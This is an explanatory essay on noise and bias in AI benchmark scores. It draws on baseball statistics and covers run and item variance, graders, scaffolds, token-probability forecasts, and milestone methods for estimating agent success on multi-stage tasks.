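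A one-run record like theirs is also less remarkable than it looks. A team with an even chance in each game would win at least nine of ten games about once in 93 tries. If all 30 teams had played ten one-run games at even odds, the chance of at least one team winning nine or more would be over 25%.

The Rays finished with 98 wins and 64 losses, according to ESPN's *Tampa Bay Rays* (2026). After those first 41 games, they won 70 and lost 51, a winning percentage of .579. Their early BaseRuns record of .558 was much closer to this than their actual early record of .683. One team is weak evidence, especially one that drew attention for its extreme record, since extreme records usually move back toward average. At the end of the season, the Rays' record was still better than both estimates. Before the Rays and Yankees met in the playoffs, FanGraphs (2026) noted that the Yankees were better by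 those estimates, despite winning five fewer games.

### Luck in the components

Even a perfect correction for sequencing would not remove the luck in the hits themselves. The best-known work on this began in January 2001, when Voros McCracken argued in Baseball Prospectus' *Pitching and Defense* that the number of hits a pitcher allows is not very meaningful in judging the pitcher. *Can pitchers prevent hits on balls in play?* (Tippett, 2003) describes how McCracken divided the usual statistics into two groups. The first contained strikeouts, walks, hit batters and home runs, because the pitcher controls them directly. The second contained hits on balls in play, meaning balls that fielders have a chance to reach.

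McCracken found little if any difference between major-league pitchers in how often balls in play against them became hits. Luck can easily hide small differences. If 30% of balls in play normally become hits, a pitcher who allows 600 balls in play will have a rate below about 28% or above about 32% in one season out of three by chance alone. So a pitcher can look much better or worse from one year to the next without having changed.

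Later work softened the claim. Within weeks, a reply to readers at Baseball Prospectus conceded that pitchers probably differ a little on balls in play. *Preventing Base Hits*, which covers the 1991 to 2001 seasons, presents evidence that fielders matter more than pitchers in preventing hits. The Hardball Times' *What’s a batted ball to do?* concludes that the basic result has held up reasonably well after various revisions.

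An analyst rating a pitcher should therefore give more weight to strikeouts, walks and home runs than to hits on balls in play. Rating a whole team is different, because the fielders are part of the team. Blake reports that the 2026 Rays allowed 3.46 earned runs per nine innings, while a formula based mainly on their pitchers' strikeouts, walks and home runs gave 3.98. Some of that difference may be luck, but the Rays also had one of the best outfield defenses in the majors. Leaving out balls in play would discard the fielders' skill along with the luck. Similarly, a scaffold's contribution should count when rating an AI product, but it can mislead someone who wants to rate the model alone.

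A rough calculation shows how much luck remains in a team's components. Suppose its batters put 4,000 balls in play and 30% normally become hits. The standard deviation from chance is about 29 hits, or about 19 runs, since a single is worth about 0.66 runs more than an out in Davenport's estimator. The team's opponents have similar luck, and because variances add, the combined standard deviation is about 27 runs. The same calculation for home runs, with about 180 for each side, gives about 31 runs. Combining the two gives about 41 runs, or roughly four wins at the usual rate of ten runs per win.

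The gaps between actual and second-order wins give a similar answer. A season of coin flips has a variance of about 40 wins squared, and the 2025 gaps account for about 26 of that. If the gaps were all luck, and independent of the luck in the components, the remaining 14 would give second-order wins a standard error of nearly four wins. Cameron found that BaseRuns gaps were typically closer to four wins than five. Gaps of that size would leave a standard error of almost five wins. Second-order wins are therefore less noisy than actual wins, but they still contain a lot of luck.

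Second-order wins also use only one season. Projections, which forecast a team's results from its current players, can draw on those players' earlier seasons. For the 2014 to 2024 seasons, Clemens found that projections had a correlation of 0.610 with second-half records, compared with 0.576 for Pythagorean records and 0.563 for actual records. A version of the projections that relied on statistics from the season to date did worse than his game-by-game method, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from the extra years of data.

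Sullivan had found a similar pattern in FanGraphs' *How Best To Predict the Season's Second Half*, using 120 team-seasons from 2014 to 2017. His best forecast weighted projections at 0.75, actual records at 0.14 and Pythagorean records at 0.12. The 20 teams whose first-half records were furthest above their second-half projections had won 59.6% of their games. They were projected to win 51.1% of the rest and won 51.7%.

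## Noise in benchmark scores, and why re-adding sub-scores does not remove it

A developer can directly measure how much a fixed AI model's score varies by giving it the same items a hundred times, because the model can start fresh on every run. People are harder to retest because they cannot completely forget what they thought the first time, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. In baseball, nobody can replay the Guardians' 2025 season to see how often a team that good would win 88 games, so an analyst has to infer the luck from formulas.

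Rerunning the benchmark reveals only part of the noise, though. Several other things could have changed the model's score, and each needs its own kind of repetition to average out.

| Source of variation | What averages it out |
|---|---|
| Which items the benchmark contains | More items |
| Random generation from run to run | More runs or more items |
| The grader | More graders |
| The prompt and scaffold | More prompts and scaffolds |
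| The training checkpoint | More checkpoints or training runs |

Some of these can count as either noise or bias, depending on what stays fixed. A lenient grader biases scores for as long as the developer keeps using it, but the leniency would average out over many different graders.

### Items and runs

Much of the recent work on this subject starts from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which splits the noise in a score into two parts. Suppose a model has a probability p of getting a given item right, close to 1 for easy items and close to 0 for hard ones. If a benchmark has n independent items and the model answers each one K times, then

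variance of the score = (variance of p across items + average of p × (1 − p) / K) / n

Item noise comes from the variance of p across items, because another set of items might have been easier or harder. Run noise comes from the average of p × (1 − p), because the model may answer the same item differently next time. Only the run noise is divided by K, so extra runs don't reduce the item noise.

In the paper's worked example, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 and the average of p × (1 − p) is 1/6. On a benchmark of 500 items, the standard error would be 2.24 percentage points with one run of each item, 1.83 with two and 1.58 with four. It would not fall below 1.29 points even with unlimited runs. A benchmark of 1,500 items would have a standard error of 1.29 points with one run of each item.

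New items reduce both kinds of noise, so a developer with a fixed budget does best to run many items once each. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for rewritten versions of a coding task, where one run on each of many versions gives the lowest variance. But most benchmarks have a limited number of items, and once the model has answered them all, repeated runs are the obvious next step.

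Item noise matters only for generalized accuracy, NIST's term for performance on questions similar to those in the benchmark. Enough runs would remove nearly all the noise from benchmark accuracy.

Developers sometimes try to remove run noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against this. Suppose the items in the example are true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model would always give its more likely answer, so every p would become either 0 or 1. The run part would fall from 1/6 to 0, but the item part would rise from 1/12 to 1/4. The total for a single run would still be 1/4, and averaging over more runs would no longer reduce any of it.

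### Repeated runs of agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a software project. They ran each of 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

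Two attempts at the same task often began to differ within the first few percent of their text. An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so a small early difference can lead to a completely different approach.

Runs still differed at a temperature of zero, because the software and hardware that run large models introduce small differences. The standard deviation between runs was still above 1.5 points for some combinations. Setting the temperature to zero also changed how well the agents performed. In the simpler scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature but only 20.4% at zero.

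DeepSWE-preview in the other scaffold, at its usual temperature, averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The simple formula for 500 independent items gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run, counting both kinds of noise. Run noise therefore makes up roughly half of the variance. Averaging ten runs would reduce the standard error to about 1.6 points, and no number of runs would reduce it below about 1.5.

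Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. That many runs can show whether a change helped on these 500 tasks, but not whether it would help on similar tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) likewise found that ranking coding-agent configurations takes tens of runs, although a few attempts are enough to pick out one good piece of work.

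Scores on long, specialized tasks can be even noisier. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues gave a coding agent four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. They varied the agent's instructions, time limit, model and other settings, and ran each configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished the task on some runs but not on others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, 53.9% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration.

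The simplest model of run noise treats each attempt as an independent flip of the same weighted coin. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that repeated evaluations vary more than this predicts. Their statistical model predicts the chance of success from each agent's ability and each task's difficulty. It fit much better when they added a parameter that lets results spread more widely than coin flips would, both on the mathematics problems of AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. HoF-Bench (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known security flaws, reports the same pattern.

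The extra variation has more than one possible explanation. An agent may be better at some tasks than its overall ability and the task's difficulty would suggest. Its chance of success on each task would then be fixed but different from the prediction. Adding more tasks would average out the difference, but adding more runs of the same tasks would not. Alternatively, conditions may change between batches of runs, for example because a server is busy. Spreading the runs over several days would help with that.

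### Comparing two models on the same items

Part of the item noise cancels when two models answer the same items, because an easy set of items raises both scores. Analysts take advantage of this with a paired comparison, which looks at the difference between the models on each item. For models A and B,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same items. The more they agree, the less noise there is in the difference between their scores.

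Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the gap between them. Suppose on 500 items model A gets 40 right that model B gets wrong, and B gets 25 right that A gets wrong. A leads by 15 items, or 3 percentage points. The standard error of the lead is about the square root of 40 + 25, or 8.1 items, so the lead falls just short of the 1.96 standard errors usually required for statistical significance. If the counts were 20 and 5, A would still lead by 15 items, but the standard error would be only 5 items, and the lead would be clear.

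Wang made paired comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found, as a rule of thumb, that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For a model that scores 70% on 500 items, a gap of about 4 points is therefore statistically significant, while an unpaired comparison would need a gap of nearly 6.

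Wang also found that run noise is usually larger than item noise in paired comparisons. Models with similar scores tend to do well on the same items, so most of the item noise cancels, but the randomness in each model's answers remains. Averaging repeated runs therefore improves a paired comparison more than it improves either model's own score. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models scoring around 50% need to differ by about 11 points in an unpaired comparison of single runs for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

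All of Wang's data come from tests that score answers as correct or incorrect, and the analysis does not account for groups of related items. A statistically significant difference may also be unimportant. In one of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and another has a 61% chance. With enough runs, the second reliably scores higher, but both would get every question right if they answered each one many times and used the majority answer.

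### Graders, prompts and scaffolds

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much each part of an evaluation contributes to the variance of its result. In one test, three language models judged whether each of 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate was safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular responses added another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%.

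The pattern was very different on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects that needs no judge. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompts for only 2.7%. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that did not tell the models to answer with a letter, and the evaluation cut off many of the responses to it. Including that prompt and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

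*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that having a model answer again produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as having the judges grade the same answers again. This need not contradict the finding about judges, because the benchmark used the same panel of judges throughout. Regrading measures how consistent a panel is with itself, so a panel that is consistently too lenient would still do well on that measure.

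More data can even make such errors harder to notice. Messing simulated evaluations that used one judge and one prompt to predict people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. The usual 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because they had narrowed around the result for the one judge and prompt used.

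Scaffolds cause a similar problem when the goal is to rate the model alone. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold moved one model's average reward on a customer-service benchmark by up to 0.267 and changed the models' ranking. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet in one scaffold and came last in another. Each combination of model and scaffold was tested on only 15 tasks, with one run per task, so chance may account for some of these differences.

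Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, on nine agent benchmarks. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of particular pairings of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because the tasks would still run in the same few scaffolds. Most of these benchmarks had two scaffolds and none had more than three, so the estimates for individual benchmarks are imprecise.

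Leaderboards often leave this variation out of their error bars. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, calculates its intervals only from repeated runs of the same tasks. Among 17 models, those intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffold, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

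Scores also depend on the computer that runs the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. At first, looser limits mainly prevented crashes on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Beyond about three times the recommended resources, looser limits let the agent use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

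Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, though it has not measured this formally. It suggests being skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the models ran under documented, matching conditions.

### Training checkpoints

A developer choosing between two sets of training data faces another kind of noise. A model's score can rise or fall from one checkpoint (a copy saved during training) to the next without any lasting change in skill. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied this with 465 language models and 30 benchmarks in *Signal and Noise*. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, the score on ARC Challenge, a science test, varied over a range of 1.7 points.

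The study defined a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the scores at the last few checkpoints, and its signal as the gap between the best and worst models, both relative to the average score. To test whether the ratio of signal to noise shows how useful a benchmark is for planning, the researchers took 25 sets of training data and compared the ranking of small models with the ranking of one-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. Benchmarks with a higher ratio better predicted the larger models' ranking from the smaller models' ranking. The ratio explained about 63% of the variation in how well benchmarks did this, while neither signal nor noise was much use alone.

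The items stay the same from one checkpoint to the next, so this measure leaves out item noise. Scores on a benchmark with very few items could be steady during training and still poorly predict how the model would do on new items. For someone evaluating a released model, the checkpoint is fixed, so variation between checkpoints matters only if they want to judge the training method.

### Adding the sub-scores back together

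Suppose that the 500-item test on which a model scored 70% covers three topics.

| Topic | Items | Correct answers | Sub-score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 200 | 160 | 80% | 2.8 points |
| Geometry | 100 | 60 | 60% | 4.9 points |
| Number theory | 200 | 130 | 65% | 3.4 points |

The obvious way to estimate overall skill from these sub-scores is to weight each one by its share of the items:

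0.4 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.4 × 65% = 32% + 12% + 26% = 70%

Weighting each sub-score by its topic's share of the items and adding the results always gives the headline score again. If a topic has n of the benchmark's N items and the model gets c of those n right, the sub-score is c / n and its weight is n / N, so their product is c / N. Adding up c / N over the topics gives the total number of correct answers divided by N, which is how the developer calculated the headline score.

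This argument holds whichever answers were correct. If the model guesses five more geometry items correctly on a lucky run, its geometry sub-score rises by 5 points, and the headline and recombined scores both rise by 1 point. Because the two scores are equal on every possible run, they have the same noise and bias.

The sub-scores can improve the estimate of how large the noise is, but they don't make the score itself more precise. If the benchmark always has 200, 100 and 200 items on these topics, combining the three standard errors gives 2.01 points. The simple formula gives slightly more, 2.05, because it treats this fixed mix of topics as random.

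Results for individual items help even more with measuring run noise. Wang simulated five runs of 100 items and estimated the noise both from the five overall scores and from the variation on each item across runs. The estimates from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the item-level estimates.

Weighting the three topics equally gives (80 + 60 + 65) / 3, or 68.3%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. This is slightly noisier than the headline score because geometry, which has the fewest items, now counts for more. The equal-weight score estimates how well the model would do on a test with equal amounts of each topic, which may be more useful to some users. It is 1.7 points lower than the headline score because the weights changed, not because any luck was removed.

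The choice of weights can also decide which model comes first. A second model with 70% in algebra, 75% in geometry and 66% in number theory would have a headline score of 69.4%, just behind the first model. With equal weights it would have 70.3% and lead by 2 points. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that model rankings differ substantially between MMLU subjects.

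In baseball, adding up a team's singles, doubles, triples and home runs likewise gives its total hits, with all the luck still in them. But runs depend on the order of events, so a run estimator can remove some of the luck. On the 500-item test, each correct answer is worth 0.2 points regardless of order, so a plain average has no sequencing luck to remove.

Davenport's equivalent runs are close to a plain sum, but they still remove sequencing luck because the actual runs they replace are not a plain sum. The way the headline score combines its parts matters, not the way the estimate does. Sub-scores could therefore help if the headline combines its parts non-linearly, for example by counting a long task only when every stage succeeds. They could also help if an analyst adds information the headline leaves out, such as each item's difficulty or other models' results on the same topics.

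Sub-scores can also show where more runs would be most useful. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports five identical runs of the model GLM-5.1. The overall index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. About 60% of the variance came from one component, formal verification, which checks whether the agent completed the task. Of 32 test cases, 15 passed this check every time, one failed every time and 16 gave mixed results. A developer could reduce the noise by concentrating further runs on those 16 cases, since the others contribute little to it. Recombining the old scores would not have this effect.

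Heineman and colleagues used their noise estimates to leave out the noisiest parts of benchmarks. They found subsets with fewer than half the original items that predicted larger models' performance better than the full benchmarks did. Leaving out a topic gives it a weight of zero, so a score from such a subset may be good for choosing training data and still be a poor measure of the skills that the full benchmark covers.

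## Estimating success on all-or-nothing tasks from their stages

Many AI tasks give no credit for a partly correct answer. A program with one wrong character may fail all its tests, and an agent that completes nine stages of a ten-stage task scores the same as one that completes none. Similarly, a baseball team can put a runner on base in every inning and still lose 1–0. Unlike an average, an all-or-nothing score requires every part to succeed, so the parts' separate success rates may reveal more than the final result. Estimating success on the whole task from those rates is the closest AI counterpart to second-order wins.

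### Exact-match answers

Suppose a question has one acceptable answer, which the model has to reproduce exactly. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the answer is L tokens long, and the model has the same probability p of getting each token right once the earlier ones are right, then

probability of a correct answer = p^L

For an answer of 20 tokens, a small change in p makes a large difference:

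| Probability of each token | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12.2% |
| 95% | 35.8% |
| 99% | 81.8% |

A model that improves steadily on single tokens can therefore seem to acquire an ability suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps might be a mirage produced by the choice of metric. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), summarizes their evidence that abilities which appear abruptly under exact match improve smoothly under token-level measures. But according to another survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), some jumps remain under continuous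 metrics, for instance when models that differ only in their random starting point fall into two separate groups.

Real tokens vary in difficulty, so the exact calculation multiplies their individual probabilities. Each probability already takes the earlier tokens into account, so the calculation does not assume that the tokens are independent. A developer who can read these probabilities can work out the chance of a correct answer without generating any answers. For 20 tokens at 90% each, the chance is 12.2%. Measuring that rate from repeated runs, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, would take about 720 runs. The calculation removes all the run noise from the item but does not reduce the noise from the choice of items.

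The individual probabilities matter because an average can hide one hard token. Suppose a ten-token answer has nine tokens at 99% and one at 10%. The true chance of success is about 9%, but raising the average token probability, 90.1%, to the tenth power gives 35%.

Multiplying token probabilities covers only one wording of the answer, though. A model that writes "twelve" instead of "12" may be right without matching the stored text. Current models also tend to reason at length before they answer, and their chance of answering correctly depends on the reasoning they happen to write, so the developer would have to sample many lines of reasoning, which brings back the run noise.

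### Forecasting accuracy from token probabilities

Developers also want to use token probabilities to forecast how well a larger model will do. Their usual measure is the loss, which is the average of −log(p) over the tokens of some text. A lower loss means the model gave the actual text a higher probability.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the probability models assigned to the reference solutions tracked their pass rates more closely than the amount of computation used in training did. The exact-match formula would lead us to expect this kind of result, since the reference solution is one way of getting the answer right.

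Multiple-choice tests are less straightforward because accuracy also depends on the wrong choices. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calculates a probability for the text of each choice, adjusts it for length, and marks the question correct if the right choice has the highest result. If the adjusted values are 40% for the right choice and 45% and 15% for the others, the model gets the question wrong. If they change to 36%, 34% and 30%, it gets the question right, even though the right choice has become less likely.

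Forecasts of task performance from loss have a mixed record. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance, after a suitable transformation, closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the trend.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes part of the problem to averaging, which hides differences between tokens. Its method gives a neural network the individual token losses and the model's accuracy at earlier points in training. Across 66 tasks, the forecasts missed the actual accuracy by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve fitted to the loss. Because the network also uses past accuracy, the gain does not come from the token losses alone. Swartz's best forecast of baseball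 records likewise combined actual wins with second-order wins.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) instead predicts the logarithm of accuracy directly from the model's size and the amount of training data, without using token probabilities. Its main formula assumes that unlimited computation would bring perfect accuracy, but mislabeled or ambiguous questions can make that impossible.

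### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026, token probabilities became part of a public argument about how to limit AI development. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, when the loss is calculated with natural logarithms. The essay included OpenAI's own figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that these figures cover 13 models tested on company code that OpenAI had kept out of their training.

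According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had reached about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If the loss is per token, this fall of only 0.23 makes a typical 20-token passage of the same code about a hundred times as likely, because e^(20 × 0.23) is about 100.

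On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Four days later, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

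This omission is large. The Rupture Brief reports from Kaplan's figures that GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improve 52% as fast as the best open-weight models do overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Perplexity has very little noise, but it is a biased estimate of what a finished model can do. BaseRuns is similarly biased when it leaves out a team's good baserunning.

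### The milestone method

For an agent working through a long task, nobody can look up the probability of passing a stage. An evaluator has to estimate it from trials. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues proposed a way to do this for dangerous tasks, such as acquiring resources, which agents complete too rarely for ordinary testing to measure. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe how this milestone method works:

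1. The evaluator divides the task into stages that the agent must complete in a fixed order.
2. The agent makes several attempts at each stage from a prepared state, as if it had already completed the earlier ones.
3. The evaluator multiplies the success rates of the stages.

The prepared state can come from a human-written solution, as in Phuong et al., or from a saved run in which the agent itself passed the earlier stages.

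Suppose a task has four stages and the agent has a 30% chance of passing each one. Its chance of completing the task is 0.3^4 = 0.81%, or about one run in 123. An evaluator who makes 40 full runs will see no success at all 72% of the time. The relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the true rate, is

√((1 − 0.0081) / (0.0081 × 40)) = 1.75, or 175%

Only 30% of those runs reach stage two, 9% reach stage three and 2.7% reach stage four. If each run stops at its first failure, 40 full runs contain about 57 stage attempts on average, and only about one of these is at the last stage.

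The evaluator could instead divide the 57 attempts equally, with about 14 at each stage. The relative variance of a product of independent estimates is approximately the sum of their relative variances. Each stage contributes 0.7 / (0.3 × 14.2), or about 0.165, so the total is 0.66 and the relative standard error is about 81%. With so few attempts, this approximation slightly understates the error, and an exact calculation gives about 92%. Both are well below 175%. The chance of estimating zero also drops, from 72% to about 3%.

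This calculation leaves out the work of producing the prepared states. If they must come from the agent's own runs, producing one that has passed the first three stages will take about 37 full runs on average. Human-written solutions avoid these runs, but they may leave the agent in a better or worse position than its own work would.

Højmark and colleagues show that the milestone method's variance is never higher than that of full runs if the evaluator attempts each stage as many times as they would have done full runs. The milestone method then requires more work than the full runs. In the example, 40 attempts at each of the four stages would make 160 in all, and the relative standard error would be about 50%.

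### Why full runs alone are not enough

An evaluator might hope to get the same benefit by recording how far each of the 40 full runs went. Suppose 12 runs pass stage one, 4 of those pass stage two, 2 of those pass stage three and 1 passes stage four. The product of the stage rates is

12/40 × 4/12 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/40

When the stage rates are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the product is always the number of complete successes divided by the number of runs. If no run completes every stage, the product is zero. Multiplying rates that come only from the headline runs therefore reproduces the headline score, just as adding sub-scores from those runs does on an ordinary benchmark.

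Prepared states get around this by moving attempts to the later stages, while pooling uses results from the other stages to help estimate each stage's success rate. If the evaluator knows that all four stages are equally hard, all 57 attempts in the full runs can be used to estimate the same 30% success rate. The estimate for the whole task is then the pooled success rate raised to the fourth power. To a first approximation, its relative standard error is also 81%, with no preparation needed.

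The assumption of equal difficulty can be badly wrong. Stages with success rates of 60%, 30%, 30% and 15% also give an overall rate of 0.81%. But most attempts are at the easy first stage, so the pooled rate would be about 46%. Its fourth power gives an estimate of 4.4%, which is more than five times too high, and more runs would not correct the error.

Second-order wins similarly depend on data from outside the team being measured. An analyst cannot restart thousands of innings with runners already on base, so they apply a run estimator to the team, based on how hits and walks usually become runs across baseball. A comparable formula for agents would need evidence that the stages of many different tasks combine in a similar way.

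Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, borrow information across problems instead of stages to predict how many problems a model would solve if it could try each one thousands of times. If the model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem with no success in ten attempts might have a p of 5% or 0.01%. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be nearly 100% with the first value and about 63% with the second.

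Their method assumes that the problems' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. It estimates the curve from the number of successes and attempts on every problem, and gives extra attempts to the problems with the fewest successes. The researchers tested it on sets of harmful requests, mathematics problems and programming problems, using 10,000 attempts in total for each set. Its predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 attempts on every problem. But the method predicts the average for a set of problems, so it is less useful to an evaluator concerned with one particular task.

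### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for their success rates to be measured directly. The tasks had two to eight stages and included running code, searching files and solving arithmetic problems. GPT-4o attempted six of them and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted the other four. For each task, the researchers made 100 full runs and 100 attempts at each stage, starting each later stage from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous stage.

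The full runs were graded in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right result for every stage in the right order. Under final-answer grading, only the last submission counted. The table also includes the expert method, explained in the next part.

| Task (stages) | Milestone estimate | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, final answer | Expert estimate |
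|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a program (2) | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debugging (2) | 36.4% | 30% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Marathon to the Moon (2) | 17.6% | 20% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence (3) | 66.6% | 72% | 76% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle (3) | 31.7% | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt (5) | 39.2% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales (2) | 76.9% | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci numbers (3) | 24.8% | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
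| Freon volume (2) | 55.6% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling (8) | 95.2% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

Under strict grading, the milestone estimates were good. The measured rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval only on the program-editing task, where few attempts passed the first stage and those that did were of poor quality, which made them bad starting points for the second. When the researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, about four times the measured rate.

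Under final-answer grading, the measured rate was above the interval on seven of the ten tasks. Two of these, the marathon and Collatz tasks, are weak evidence, because their rates exceeded the upper limits by less than two points and a rate from 100 full runs has a standard error of about four points. The 40-point gap on the scavenger hunt and the 35-point gap on the freon task are much too large to be noise.

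Across the ten tasks, the milestone estimates average 44.4%, the strict rates 46.1% and the final-answer rates 58.2%. The milestone estimates therefore fall 13.8 points short of the final-answer rates on average. Multiplying the stage rates accounts for only 1.7 of those points, and the rest come from successful runs that did not pass every milestone in the expected way.

### Help from an expert

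If an agent never passes some stage, the milestone estimate is zero. Phuong and colleagues proposed a second method for this situation, expert best-of-N. At each step, the agent produces N possible continuations, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. The further down the list the expert goes, the more help the agent has received.

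If the expert takes continuation number i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1 / (i × (i + 1)). This factor is 1/2 for the first continuation, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The factors add up to 1 over an infinite list, so they can serve as probabilities.

Even the easiest step wrongly halves the estimate. If every continuation would have made progress, the agent needed no help and the factor should be 1. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding trivial steps, such as printing a greeting, to an easy task lowers its estimate until it matches a hard task's. No formula based on the amount of help could then give the right success rate for both tasks.

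With 16 continuations at each step and three runs per task, the method produced estimates that were far too low and had little relation to the real success rates. On the doubling task, the agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the method estimated 0.4%, which is what eight first choices in a row would produce, since (1/2)^8 is 0.39%. The method can still uncover rare behavior that ordinary runs would miss, but it does not give a usable estimate of how often an unaided agent would succeed.

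### Hidden factors and other routes

The milestone method multiplies probabilities, so each stage's rate has to be the rate among runs that passed the earlier stages. A hidden factor that affects more than one stage can violate this condition.

Suppose an agent begins a two-stage task by choosing between two software packages, with an equal chance of picking either. With the good package it passes both stages, and with the bad one it fails both, so its true success rate is 50%. An evaluator who tests each stage from a fresh state, where the agent chooses a package again, finds a success rate of 50% at each stage. Multiplying the two rates gives 25%, half the true rate. With four such stages, the product would be about 6%, while the true rate would still be 50%.

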